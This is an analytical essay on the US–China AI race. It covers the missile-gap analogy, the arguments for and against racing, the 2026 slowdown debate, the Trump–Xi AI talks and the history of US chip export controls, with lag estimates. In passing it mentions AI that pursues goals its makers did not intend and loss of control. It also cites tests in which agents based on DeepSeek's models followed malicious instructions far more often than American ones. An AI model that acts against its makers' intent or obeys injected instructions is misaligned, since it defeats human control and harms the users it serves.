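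The first doubts about a large Soviet ICBM deployment arose because the CIA had detected only six tests by August 1958, far fewer than such a deployment would require. CIA analysts later calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but found no trace of such an effort. The Air Force replied that the U-2 had not yet photographed enough of the Soviet Union. Corona satellites largely answered this objection from August 1960, when the first successful one returned more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In the spring of 1961, a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

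In September 1961 US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The Air Force still believed there had been about 50 that summer, according to the declassified text in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. The other agencies forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. They also estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, mostly within reach of Europe, so the Soviet threat was real even though the missile gap in long-range weapons was an error.

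The United States kept building missiles after it corrected its estimate of the Soviet arsenal. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that it had 40 ICBMs to the Soviet Union's 4 when it learned of the mistake in 1961, and more than 1,000 by 1965. They treat this as a case of private information, in which a state that believes it is far behind takes more risks. But the United States wrongly believed it was behind when it was ahead. Their model leaves out this danger because its states can be uncertain about a rival's position but don't hold systematically false beliefs.

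### Where the comparison with AI fails

An ICBM of the 1950s needed a launch site, bulky equipment and a railway to move it, so analysts knew what to photograph. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". A developer can copy a finished model onto more machines without building anything new, so photographs are unlikely to settle an argument about Chinese AI as they did the one about Soviet missiles.

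Analysts have much better evidence about released models, however, than the CIA had about Soviet missiles. When the CIA began reconstructing those missiles from radar and radio signals, no American had seen one up close. UK AISI can run Kimi K3.1 Pro itself and watch what it does. When anyone can download a model, an error about it as large as the missile gap would be hard to sustain.

Companies also build most AI, whereas governments directed the missile programmes. The number of competitors makes a large difference in Armstrong's model. With µ = 2 and maximum enmity, five teams face a risk of at least 60% under all three conditions, compared with 0% to 42% for two teams. With public information, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team. If the top two are both American companies, as they are on most published tests, how far a third-placed Chinese company trails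 them doesn't affect the result. In practice, an American company may mind losing to a Chinese rival more than to another American one, but the model uses a single value for enmity and so leaves out this difference.

Company interests also complicate judgments about a rival. Rendall and colleagues say that much of the lobbying for the idea of a US–China race comes from the technology industry, which they compare with earlier groups that had privileged information and exaggerated foreign threats. Convair had to rely on Air Force contacts for its claims about Soviet missiles, but AI developers hold much of the evidence themselves, so the government has fewer independent ways to check their claims.

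Finally, AI companies sell their models or release them openly. A company that does this to prove its strength also lets competitors download the model or distil its answers, whereas showing a missile to a rival doesn't give the rival a missile. The race models assume that learning about a leader never helps another team catch up, so they leave this out. Commercial pressure also encourages disclosure, so today's competition is closer to the public-information condition than the missile race was, at least for models on the market. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, whether that openness makes a race safer depends largely on how decisive the race is, and no one has measured that for AI.

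## The case for treating Chinese AI as a strategic race, and the objections

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called on Congress to launch a "Manhattan Project-like" effort to win a race to AGI. In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. Both the Commission and the administration treat AI as a race with China, but they proposed different policies. The Commission wanted a crash programme to build AGI first, while the administration wanted to remove regulation, speed up the building of data centres and spread American technology around the world.

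The full argument for a strategic race has five premises:

1. Advanced AI will give a country great military and economic power.
2. A lead in AI can last, or even grow.
3. China is able and willing to take the lead.
4. Chinese leadership would be worse for American security than American leadership.
5. Racing improves America's chances at an acceptable risk.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, reconstruct the argument in much the same way. They add that it requires AGI to be feasible soon, because there would be no need to hurry if AGI were decades away.

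### Four contests with one name

People use "the AI race" for at least four contests, and the two countries' positions differ in each.

| Contest | What a country could gain | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Human-level systems before its rival | The US, by roughly four to eight months on most tests of released models |
| Adoption | Higher output from factories, offices and services | China in industrial robots; no clear leader overall |
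| Military use | Better weapons, hacking and command | Unknown, since much of the evidence is secret |
| World markets | Customers, income and influence over standards | The US in chips and the strongest models; China in open-weight models |

Only the contest for AGI might have a finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that there is no such thing as a GDP race, because no level of output ends the competition. The same is true of AI adoption, where a country that starts late can still catch up and both countries can gain. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues similarly that AI as a whole has no "shiny medal for first place".

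The Trump administration has mostly treated the AI race as a contest for market share. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Officials with this view have no obvious need for a Manhattan Project. Even so, the fear of permanent defeat, which makes sense only in the contest for AGI, makes policies about market share seem more urgent.

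### From capability to power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the boldest version of the first premise in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He expects swarms of autonomous drones, hacking that could cripple much of an enemy's forces, and missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. He also thinks economic growth could reach tens of percent a year.

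In *Superpowers and AGI*, CNAS agrees that AGI could matter this much but denies that it would turn into dominance automatically. A state would have to use it for particular valuable tasks, at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes that might prove unworkable. CNAS names five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power:

- **Economic growth and productive capacity.** AGI could do a great deal of work, but only where it is cheaper or better than people and ordinary software.
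- **Influence over the world's information.** A country whose systems answer most people's questions could shape what they believe, unless they stop trusting those systems.
- **New military capabilities.** A better drone design still needs a factory, trained units and commanders who are willing to rely on it.
- **Misalignment or loss of control.** An AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend could weaken the state that built it, and others too.
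- **Downstream political effects.** Mass unemployment or unrest could weaken a country that was ahead in the technology.

The first three could help whoever builds AGI, while loss of control and political upheaval could leave the winner worse off. China's manufacturing strength also complicates Aschenbrenner's argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and doubt that AI will quickly bring military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. If so, the United States could design better drones and still face a rival able to build many more.

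Nuclear weapons set another limit. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even from a superintelligent attacker. Rendall and colleagues reply that a state might still fear for its arsenal and become quick to use it in a crisis.

None of this refutes the modest form of the premise, that AI is useful to any military. AI already finds software flaws and carries out attacks that once took human experts many hours. That is a reason to invest in AI and defend against it, but it would justify a race that takes priority over almost everything else only if the advantage also lasted.

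### How long could a lead last?

Suppose two economies are the same size, and AI raises growth from 3% to 30% a year in the country that gets it first. After ten years, that country's economy would be about ten times as large as its rival's if the rival never got the same AI. If the rival got it eight months later, the leader would end up only about 17% ahead. In this example, nearly all of the danger depends on the rival never getting the same AI.

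People who expect a lasting lead in AI usually speak of a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. According to *Transformer*, the idea gained ground among Biden administration officials after ChatGPT appeared, along with the beliefs that AGI was near and would arrive suddenly. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in exercises at RAND, participants who thought AGI would reward the first mover favoured more aggressive responses, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

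Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any single step in AI would be decisive. They imagine numbered levels of capability, where an AI at level 30 might let its owner dominate a rival at level 15 but give it little power over a rival at level 29. The leader would therefore need to be many levels ahead, and its rivals could steal its models, distil them or sabotage its data centres before it got that far. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years, and the Lowy Institute article predicts that Chinese laboratories would also soon match a rival's superintelligence.

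To show how quickly leads disappear, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. These look like leaderboard percentages of the same kind as Stanford's 2.7%, which depend on an arbitrary zero. Epoch AI's lag in months is better evidence, and it also suggests that leads are short, because the longest one since 2023 lasted fourteen months.

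The best reply is that past lags come from a period when people did most of the research. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would build better AI systems, which would build better ones still, so a small lead in time would become a very large lead in ability. If a new level of ability arrives every six months, an eight-month lead amounts to a little more than one level. If AI systems doing the research cut that time to two weeks, the same lead would amount to about seventeen levels.

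That calculation assumes the lag stays at eight months while everything else speeds up. A rival that could steal a model or copy the leader's methods might follow much faster than it does today. A rapid intelligence explosion would also make it harder for the leader to control its own systems, and without control it would have no decisive advantage. A more useful question, from another RAND report, is when an early lead in AGI becomes self-reinforcing and when it is only a temporary head start. Nobody yet has the evidence to answer it, so the second premise remains a serious but unproven possibility.

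### Did the race begin as a fiction?

Warnings that China is determined to win go back almost a decade. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the warning was "just being used as a sales pitch", according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites.

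*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who says that the story of a US–China race started out as a fiction and "in significant regards" still is one. He argues that a race requires at least two sides trying to win, and he finds that almost all the people promoting the stronger versions of the story are in the West. He thinks the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke write that they see no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project and that most influential policy advisers in China don't expect AGI soon.

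Many promoters of the race stood to gain from it. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement saying "America Must Win the AI War". In 2022, his company had won a $249 million Pentagon contract. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing his essays, and it now manages over $1.5 billion, mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

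A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false. Transformer's article is also less independent of Ó hÉigeartaigh than it may look, because its author based it on a paper the two produced together. The site discloses that its main funder also supported CSET and RAND, two of the institutions it credits with shaping Biden's policy. Agreeing that there is a race settles very little about what to do, because the companies disagree about what it requires. Anthropic has cited China to argue for chip controls, Nvidia has called such controls misguided, and a Meta-funded advocacy group has used the race to oppose state AI laws.

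Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is convincing about AGI but weaker about competition in general, because China has openly aimed to lead the world in AI since 2017 and has invested heavily. He and Loke also wrote before the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which mentions general AI but only commits China to exploring it.

Supporters of racing can reply that intentions can change faster than capabilities, so they would rather plan for what China might do in three years than rely on what its leaders want now. Aschenbrenner predicted that the Communist Party would eventually wake up to AGI, but an American crash programme is one of the things most likely to cause that. Anyone who uses the prediction to defend racing has to explain why racing wouldn't bring about the change they fear.

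### "Red Lines" and the dangers that don't depend on a lead

CNAS's *Red Lines* (June 2026) makes the most detailed recent case that Chinese AI threatens American security. It examines seven developers (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai) and divides the risks into three areas. Chinese systems could strengthen China's military and hackers, and perhaps help with biological weapons. They could improve censorship, surveillance and espionage. They could also make other countries' economies dependent on Chinese technology.

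The Communist Party could use the systems directly, but CNAS also worries about the spread of cheap and free models. A company that builds its software on a Chinese model may take on security flaws or political bias "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

CNAS recommends judging these risks by what Chinese systems can do rather than by how far they trail American ones. It warns that policy based on rankings leads to complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. UK AISI's tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro support this approach, because a hacker who downloads the model can attack a network just as well whether the best American model is one month ahead or ten.

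Some of the evidence became dated quickly. CNAS says that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions, citing CAISI's September 2025 tests. CAISI's later tests found that publicly available attacks of this type failed against GLM-5.2. Chinese models clearly differ in how secure they are, so the risk comes from particular models more than from Chinese AI as a whole. CNAS also wrote that no Chinese AI developer had faced US sanctions "of any kind" since 2024, but the Commerce Department added Z.ai to the Entity List in January 2025.

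CNAS mostly recommends ways to find problems sooner. It wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release, the Energy Department to run classified tests, and the State Department to meet allies every month. By June the government had published only three assessments, each weeks or months late. CAISI and its British partner were faster in July, when they assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability within a week.

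These measures would be worthwhile even if nobody were racing. *Red Lines* weakens one step of the argument for a race, because a larger American lead would not make Chinese models less capable, and more advanced American models might give Chinese companies better material to distil. A lead could still help with defence if American models found software flaws and produced fixes, and companies applied those fixes before attackers could use the flaws.

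Leadership may matter more for how the world uses AI. *Promethean Rivalry* (CNAS, 2025) covers the norms of warfare, the power of states over their citizens, bioethics and catastrophic risks, as well as military and economic advantage. A country that leads in AI can influence all of these, and many people would reasonably prefer that country to be a democracy. Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator in the United States. The fourth premise is still plausible, but it assumes that both countries keep control of their AI, which a race could make less likely.

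### Would racing improve the odds?

Aschenbrenner addressed the danger of losing control of AI by arguing that, with a healthy lead, the United States could "cash in" part of it and slow down at the critical moment to make its systems safe. Some supporters of racing also think safety research needs the most advanced models, both to study and eventually to do the research. If they are right, slowing AI down would slow safety research too. Racing would also bring medical and economic benefits sooner.

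Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer with a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer's "safety range" is the highest level of capability it can handle safely, and its "capability frontier" is the level it has reached. The developer is safe while the frontier stays within the range. Testing can show that the frontier is about to leave the range, but the warning is useful only if the developer can stop, and a race discourages stopping. Racing also gives researchers less time to study each generation of models. If development goes twice as fast, they have half as long before the next generation replaces it.

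Some dangers would also remain even if safety research succeeded. An AI that does exactly what its owner wants could help a small group seize power, and a state that expects to lose the race could start a war to avoid losing. People could also gradually lose control over decisions as they come to depend on AI. Dealing with these dangers takes laws, treaties and public debate, which are all slow.

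Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on a government willing to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little concern for safety in the Trump administration. The plan also depends on China not attacking an opponent that is approaching superintelligence. They think nuclear powers are unlikely to go to war over data centres alone. They are more worried about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war.

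Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. They cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage, and the value of both states racing from 2 to 1, because of the added danger.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 1 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but that is true only in the strict sense of the term. With these numbers, racing does as well as holding back if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race, so the table alone doesn't support their case.

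Their case also depends on the claim that a state's choice affects what its rival does. Let q be the chance that China races if the United States holds back, and r the chance that it races if the United States does. Holding back is then worth 3(1 − q) and racing is worth 3 − 2r, so holding back is better when q is less than two thirds of r. If r is 90% and q is 40%, holding back is worth 1.8 and racing 1.2. If China's chance of racing is 40% either way, racing is better, at 2.2 against 1.8. These numbers are only illustrative, but the two sides do disagree about how China would behave. Those who favour racing think China will decide regardless of what Washington does, while their critics think it will largely respond to Washington's choice.

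The evidence on China's motives partly supports the critics. Chinese leaders worry a lot about American chip controls and respond to them, and they have not yet pooled their resources to reach AGI. But much of China's effort to become self-reliant would probably continue whatever Washington did. The two sides may also understand each other too poorly to know whether holding back has worked.

Some proposals fall between an all-out race and trusting China. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, but they fear that if sabotage became too difficult, only missile strikes would be left. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States resilient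 enough to avoid disaster whoever gets to AGI first. *Superpowers and AGI*, from CNAS, recommends keeping American technology out of China's AI programme, talking to Beijing about AGI, and preparing to copy or steal AGI if China builds it first.

### The slowdown debate of 2026

Until 2026, most people who wanted AI companies to slow down worked outside them. On 28 July that year, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Advocates of racing also fear this process because it could turn a small lead into a large one, but they see that as a reason for the US to move faster.

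In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him. Two years earlier, Amodei had recommended an "entente" of democracies that would build AI quickly and keep key chips from their rivals. In November he set out a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under the plan, leading developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training runs, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

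President Trump took the opposite position in September. He wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, and insisted that the United States would keep leading China and everyone else. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to protect themselves from competitors. It is fair to raise that concern about Anthropic, which makes some of the strongest models, but it is less persuasive as a complete explanation because the plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own training runs.

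### Would rules hand China the lead?

American companies have used China as an argument against regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technology such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website which warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws made the same argument in Congress, which did not enact the ban. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for the Action Plan, including to argue for looser copyright rules.

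Abiri calls the underlying idea the "Regulation Sacrifice". He says it makes sense only if a lead lasts, if rules seriously slow innovation, and if the speed gained by deregulating does more for security than the rules would. He rejects all three claims. To argue that rules don't seriously slow innovation, he relies largely on studies of environmental regulation, which have generally found small effects on competitiveness, and says environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD".

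The comparison works reasonably well for safety tests and incident reports, which cost a leading developer little compared with its spending on chips, but not for a compulsory wait, which is meant to take time. If American companies waited 90 days once per generation of models and Chinese companies never did, an eight-month lead would shrink to about five months after the first wait and two after the second, and the third would eliminate it. A four-month lead in hacking would be gone by the end of the second wait.

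Those figures hold only if Chinese companies keep moving at the same speed, and they might not. If their progress depends partly on distilling new American models, delaying those models would delay them as well. This requires the American company to keep its new model from the public during the wait, because otherwise Chinese developers could spend the 90 days learning from it. The shortage of chips would also continue to hold them back. A short wait would therefore probably reduce the American lead by less than the simple subtraction suggests. A series of waits that only American companies observed would still use up a lead of this size, so Amodei's plan is much easier to defend if China accepts something similar.

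### Chinese reactions

Chinese officials and scientists have generally welcomed talk of joint safety rules but objected to American talk of dominance. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes began work in February 2025 and proposed international cooperation against "substantial AI risks". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out that July. She told Transformer that one Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is one secondhand remark, but critics of racing worry about the same effect.

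In spring 2026 two Chinese scientists joined Senator Bernie Sanders on Capitol Hill to discuss international AI rules. The head of the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, said that legislators who called for more regulation were "walking right into" Chinese propaganda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard.

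China gives up little by supporting safety talks while it is behind. If the United States alone slowed down, Chinese companies would gain, so Beijing has a reason to encourage American fears about AI. A joint slowdown would be a better test of its intentions, because it could preserve the American lead and would require China to open its laboratories and data centres to some kind of inspection. Rendall and colleagues suggest starting with research that helps both sides, such as ways to keep AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, since neither side wanted the other to have an accident.

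### The Trump–Xi talks on AI

Official talks have moved further than the rhetoric suggests. Within weeks of the Capitol Hill event, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering formal AI talks, with Bessent leading the American side. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for more talks, according to CNAS.

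Xi visited Washington for three days in September. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two governments agreed to create a communication channel for incidents involving AI and to hold a separate dialogue in November on its risks and benefits. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Wu wrote that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, and the Chinese statement on it was a single page with few details.

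The White House named the November meeting the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had simply agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The name therefore doesn't indicate a plan to discuss machines that surpass humans, and analysts can learn no more from it about either country's plans for AGI than from the old term.

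Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). A channel for reporting incidents can be useful despite this disagreement. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese network, US officials could explain the mistake before Beijing treated it as an attack. Such warnings make a race less dangerous without requiring either country to leave it.

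The announced terms don't limit what either country may build or how fast. Under an agreement to slow down, each government would need to check the other's compliance, so both would have to share information they now guard closely, such as how many advanced chips they have and what their companies are training on them. Even then, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms to reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs, so inspectors would have to look for smaller sites each year.

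## How beliefs about Chinese AI shape US export controls

The United States can slow Chinese AI without Beijing's agreement by restricting the chips that Chinese developers buy and rent. Since October 2022 it has tightened these controls, loosened them and tightened them again. Most changes followed new judgements about Chinese AI, although trade talks and lobbying also influenced them.

### From a chip's specifications to a longer lag

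The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Multiplying by the length makes comparisons fairer, because a chip can usually do twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

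For a chip above the threshold, BIS may start from a presumption of denial, which means that it will nearly always refuse, or it may weigh each application case by case. The aim is to leave Chinese developers with fewer or slower chips, and so with less compute for training, which is

C = N × P × U × T,

where N is the number of chips, P is each chip's top speed, U is the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice and T is the training time. Export controls reduce N and P. A developer can compensate by training for longer, but then its model comes out later.

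How much later depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Suppose American developers always have R times as much training compute as Chinese ones, and both know the same methods. The lag in years is then

L = ln R / ln G,

where G is the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows each year. If training runs grow fourfold a year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third (Epoch AI's estimate), G is 12. A sixfold advantage in compute then produces a lag of about nine months, and a twelvefold advantage produces twelve. Doubling the gap in compute adds only about three months, because the leader doubles its own effective compute in that time.

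The formula overstates the lag in the one case that can be checked against public data. xAI's largest known training run of 2025 was 33 times the size of Alibaba's, which implies a lag of about seventeen months under the formula. On Epoch AI's index, the lag was roughly six to nine months. Either Chinese developers had found ways to make up for the chips they lacked, or the size of a developer's largest training run is a poor indicator of how capable its models are.

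### Where the chain can break

Chinese developers can get around the controls in several ways:

- **Smuggling** raises N directly, by perhaps 140,000 chips in 2024 on CNAS's middle estimate, though smugglers' customers are scattered.
- **Renting chips abroad** has the same effect without moving any hardware into China. The early controls governed where a chip went and said much less about who used it over the internet.
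- **Chinese chips** can replace American ones, though a good chip on paper still needs reliable software. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's.
- **More efficient training** yields more ability from the same compute. This narrows the gap only while the better methods stay in China. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so American developers can apply them to far more chips.

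### What officials believed at each decision

The Biden administration imposed the first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, when China did not seem close to catching up. Some experts put the American lead at three years or more (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). Officials were chiefly worried about military uses, and they wanted a larger lead. Three weeks before the controls, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the country needed "as large of a lead as possible".

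The 2022 rule covered chips that had a total processing performance of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Because a chip had to meet both conditions to be covered, Nvidia could sell China the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the restricted models but had slower links. The rule also restricted chipmaking tools so that China couldn't make its own chips instead.

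In October 2023 BIS concluded that slower links between chips did too little to hold Chinese developers back, and it dropped link speed as a condition for restricting a chip. It also began to consider a chip's performance relative to its size, which brought some smaller chips under the controls. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368 was just below one of the new thresholds, 2,400.

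| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | Restricted since 2022 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Restricted since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 900 | Halted in April 2025, allowed again that summer |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 1,800 | Restricted |

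By January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration had become more concerned about chips reaching Chinese developers through other countries. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have let close allies buy chips freely, limited sales to most other countries, and controlled exports of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, because it thought that treating dozens of friendly countries as second-class customers would damage relations with them and could send them to Chinese suppliers.

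The Trump administration was similarly divided over the H20. In April 2025 officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip in China, citing the risk that it would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. They reversed the decision in July and soon asked for 15% of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States should sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20, which suggests that Beijing saw the sales as an attempt to make China dependent.

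In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP, in return for 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 BIS adopted case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and capped sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. Bloomberg reported that officials had judged the risk to be low because Huawei already sold systems with comparable performance. They were therefore loosening controls because they thought China was close, while members of Congress gave the same reason for tightening them.

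The most recent rule covers rented chips. On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced that it would stop Chinese companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. Unusually, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Sellers now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that the data centre will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with compute above a total TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

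That threshold equals about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, these chips would take about nineteen months to do as much computation as Alibaba used to train Qwen3-Max, so a company below the limit could run models and do research but could hardly train a leading model. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to evade the limit by splitting an order. BIS also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies, and formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of those earlier arrangements contestable.

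### DeepSeek R1 and two opposite lessons

DeepSeek's R1 made both sides of the debate more confident. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that export control had been "a failure", and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years while Chinese companies kept developing AI and chips. If China could reach the frontier anyway, the controls had achieved little and had cost American companies sales in China.

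Anthropic's Dario Amodei had drawn the opposite conclusion within days of R1's release. He argued that falling costs were normal in AI and that DeepSeek was roughly on the existing trend. In his view, the controls mattered more than before, because a company that could do so much with limited chips would do even more with unlimited ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had given this argument some support in 2024, when he told 36Kr that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money.

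The hardware details support the case for export controls more than the case against them. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 2,048 H800s for about two months. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023, so R1 showed that the 2022 rule had a serious gap, but it was a poor test of the 2023 rule that closed the gap. DeepSeek's engineers also spent much effort working around the H800's slow links between chips, so even the weaker 2022 rule made training harder.

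But the critics make a good point that controls take a long time to work. A chip bought in 2023 is still useful in 2025. A government that has to wait years for results will find it hard to tell a slow success from a failure, and supporters can always say that the effect is about to arrive.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 restarted the argument over the size of the US lead in AI. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that a day earlier, at the Aspen Security Forum, Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, gave the company's estimate of a six-to-nine-month lead. Within a week of the release, Chow wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks, and Ryan Fedasiuk told him, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

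Both critics and supporters of export controls could cite K3 as evidence, as they could R1. Critics could again ask what nearly four years of controls had achieved. Supporters could answer that Moonshot had relied on American chips in other countries, and later reporting on the company's plans confirmed that it depended heavily on them.

Both sides are comparing these models with something nobody has seen, the models that the same companies would have built without controls. Three kinds of evidence would help to separate the two readings:

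- **The chips behind each model.** If the best Chinese models still depend on Nvidia chips that companies stockpiled, smuggled or rented, closing those routes should slow them down. A leading model that a company trained entirely on Chinese chips, at a similar cost, would be strong evidence that the controls no longer bind.
- **Releases after a tightening.** Companies that rented chips abroad should fall behind companies with chips at home. If both groups keep to their old schedules for a year or more, compute was not what held them back.
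- **What buyers will risk or pay.** Companies with enough compute would have little reason to smuggle more. The continuing demand for restricted chips is a sign that they are still scarce, though companies may want many of them for serving customers and not for training.

### Estimates of the effect

*Recursive Self-Denial*, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, estimates how the total stock of AI compute in the United States would compare with all the compute available to Chinese firms in two scenarios. In one, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud providers. In the other, the United States stops smuggling and unlicensed renting and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows how many times larger the American total would be in each scenario.

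| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking struggles | 2030, if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If the American total is the same in both scenarios, Chinese firms would have about 40% less compute in 2027 under strict enforcement, which suggests that much of their supply depends on routes Washington could close. The estimates for 2030 are much less certain, since the gap under strict enforcement could be from 5 to 17.

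Rhodium Group estimates compute but doesn't convert it into a capability lag. Putting its ratios into the formula for L gives a rough estimate that strict enforcement would lengthen the lag by a little under three months in 2027 and by two and a half to six months in 2030. This assumes that each country devotes the same share of its compute to training and that G stays at 12. Faster progress in methods would shorten the lag in months, but the difference in ability might be just as large.

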